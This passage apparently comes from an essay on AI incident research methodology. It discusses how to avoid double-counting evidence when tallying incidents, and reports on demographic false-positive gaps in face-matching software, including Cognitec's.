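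A researcher who merges duplicate records, as Allmendinger and colleagues did, and then adds the published audits to the incidents would still count the laboratory's test twice. To avoid this, the researcher has to trace each record back to whoever first observed the problem.

Tests of other face-matching software on different people provide more useful confirmation. CaraComp cites a test of the most accurate system as of March 2025. For every false positive among Eastern European men aged 35 to 50, that system produced 358 among West African women over 65. These two groups may be the extremes among many, so the ratio is weak evidence of typical differences. But it suggests that large demographic gaps in false positives are not limited to Cognitec's software.

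Some articles linked to an incident contain new evidence. Wilding and Boffey's story, one of the four reports in Incident 1305, relies on the laboratory's test for the size of the bias, so it adds no second measurement. But the journalists also obtained police documents about the threshold, which are separate evidence that police knew how to reduce the bias and decided not to.
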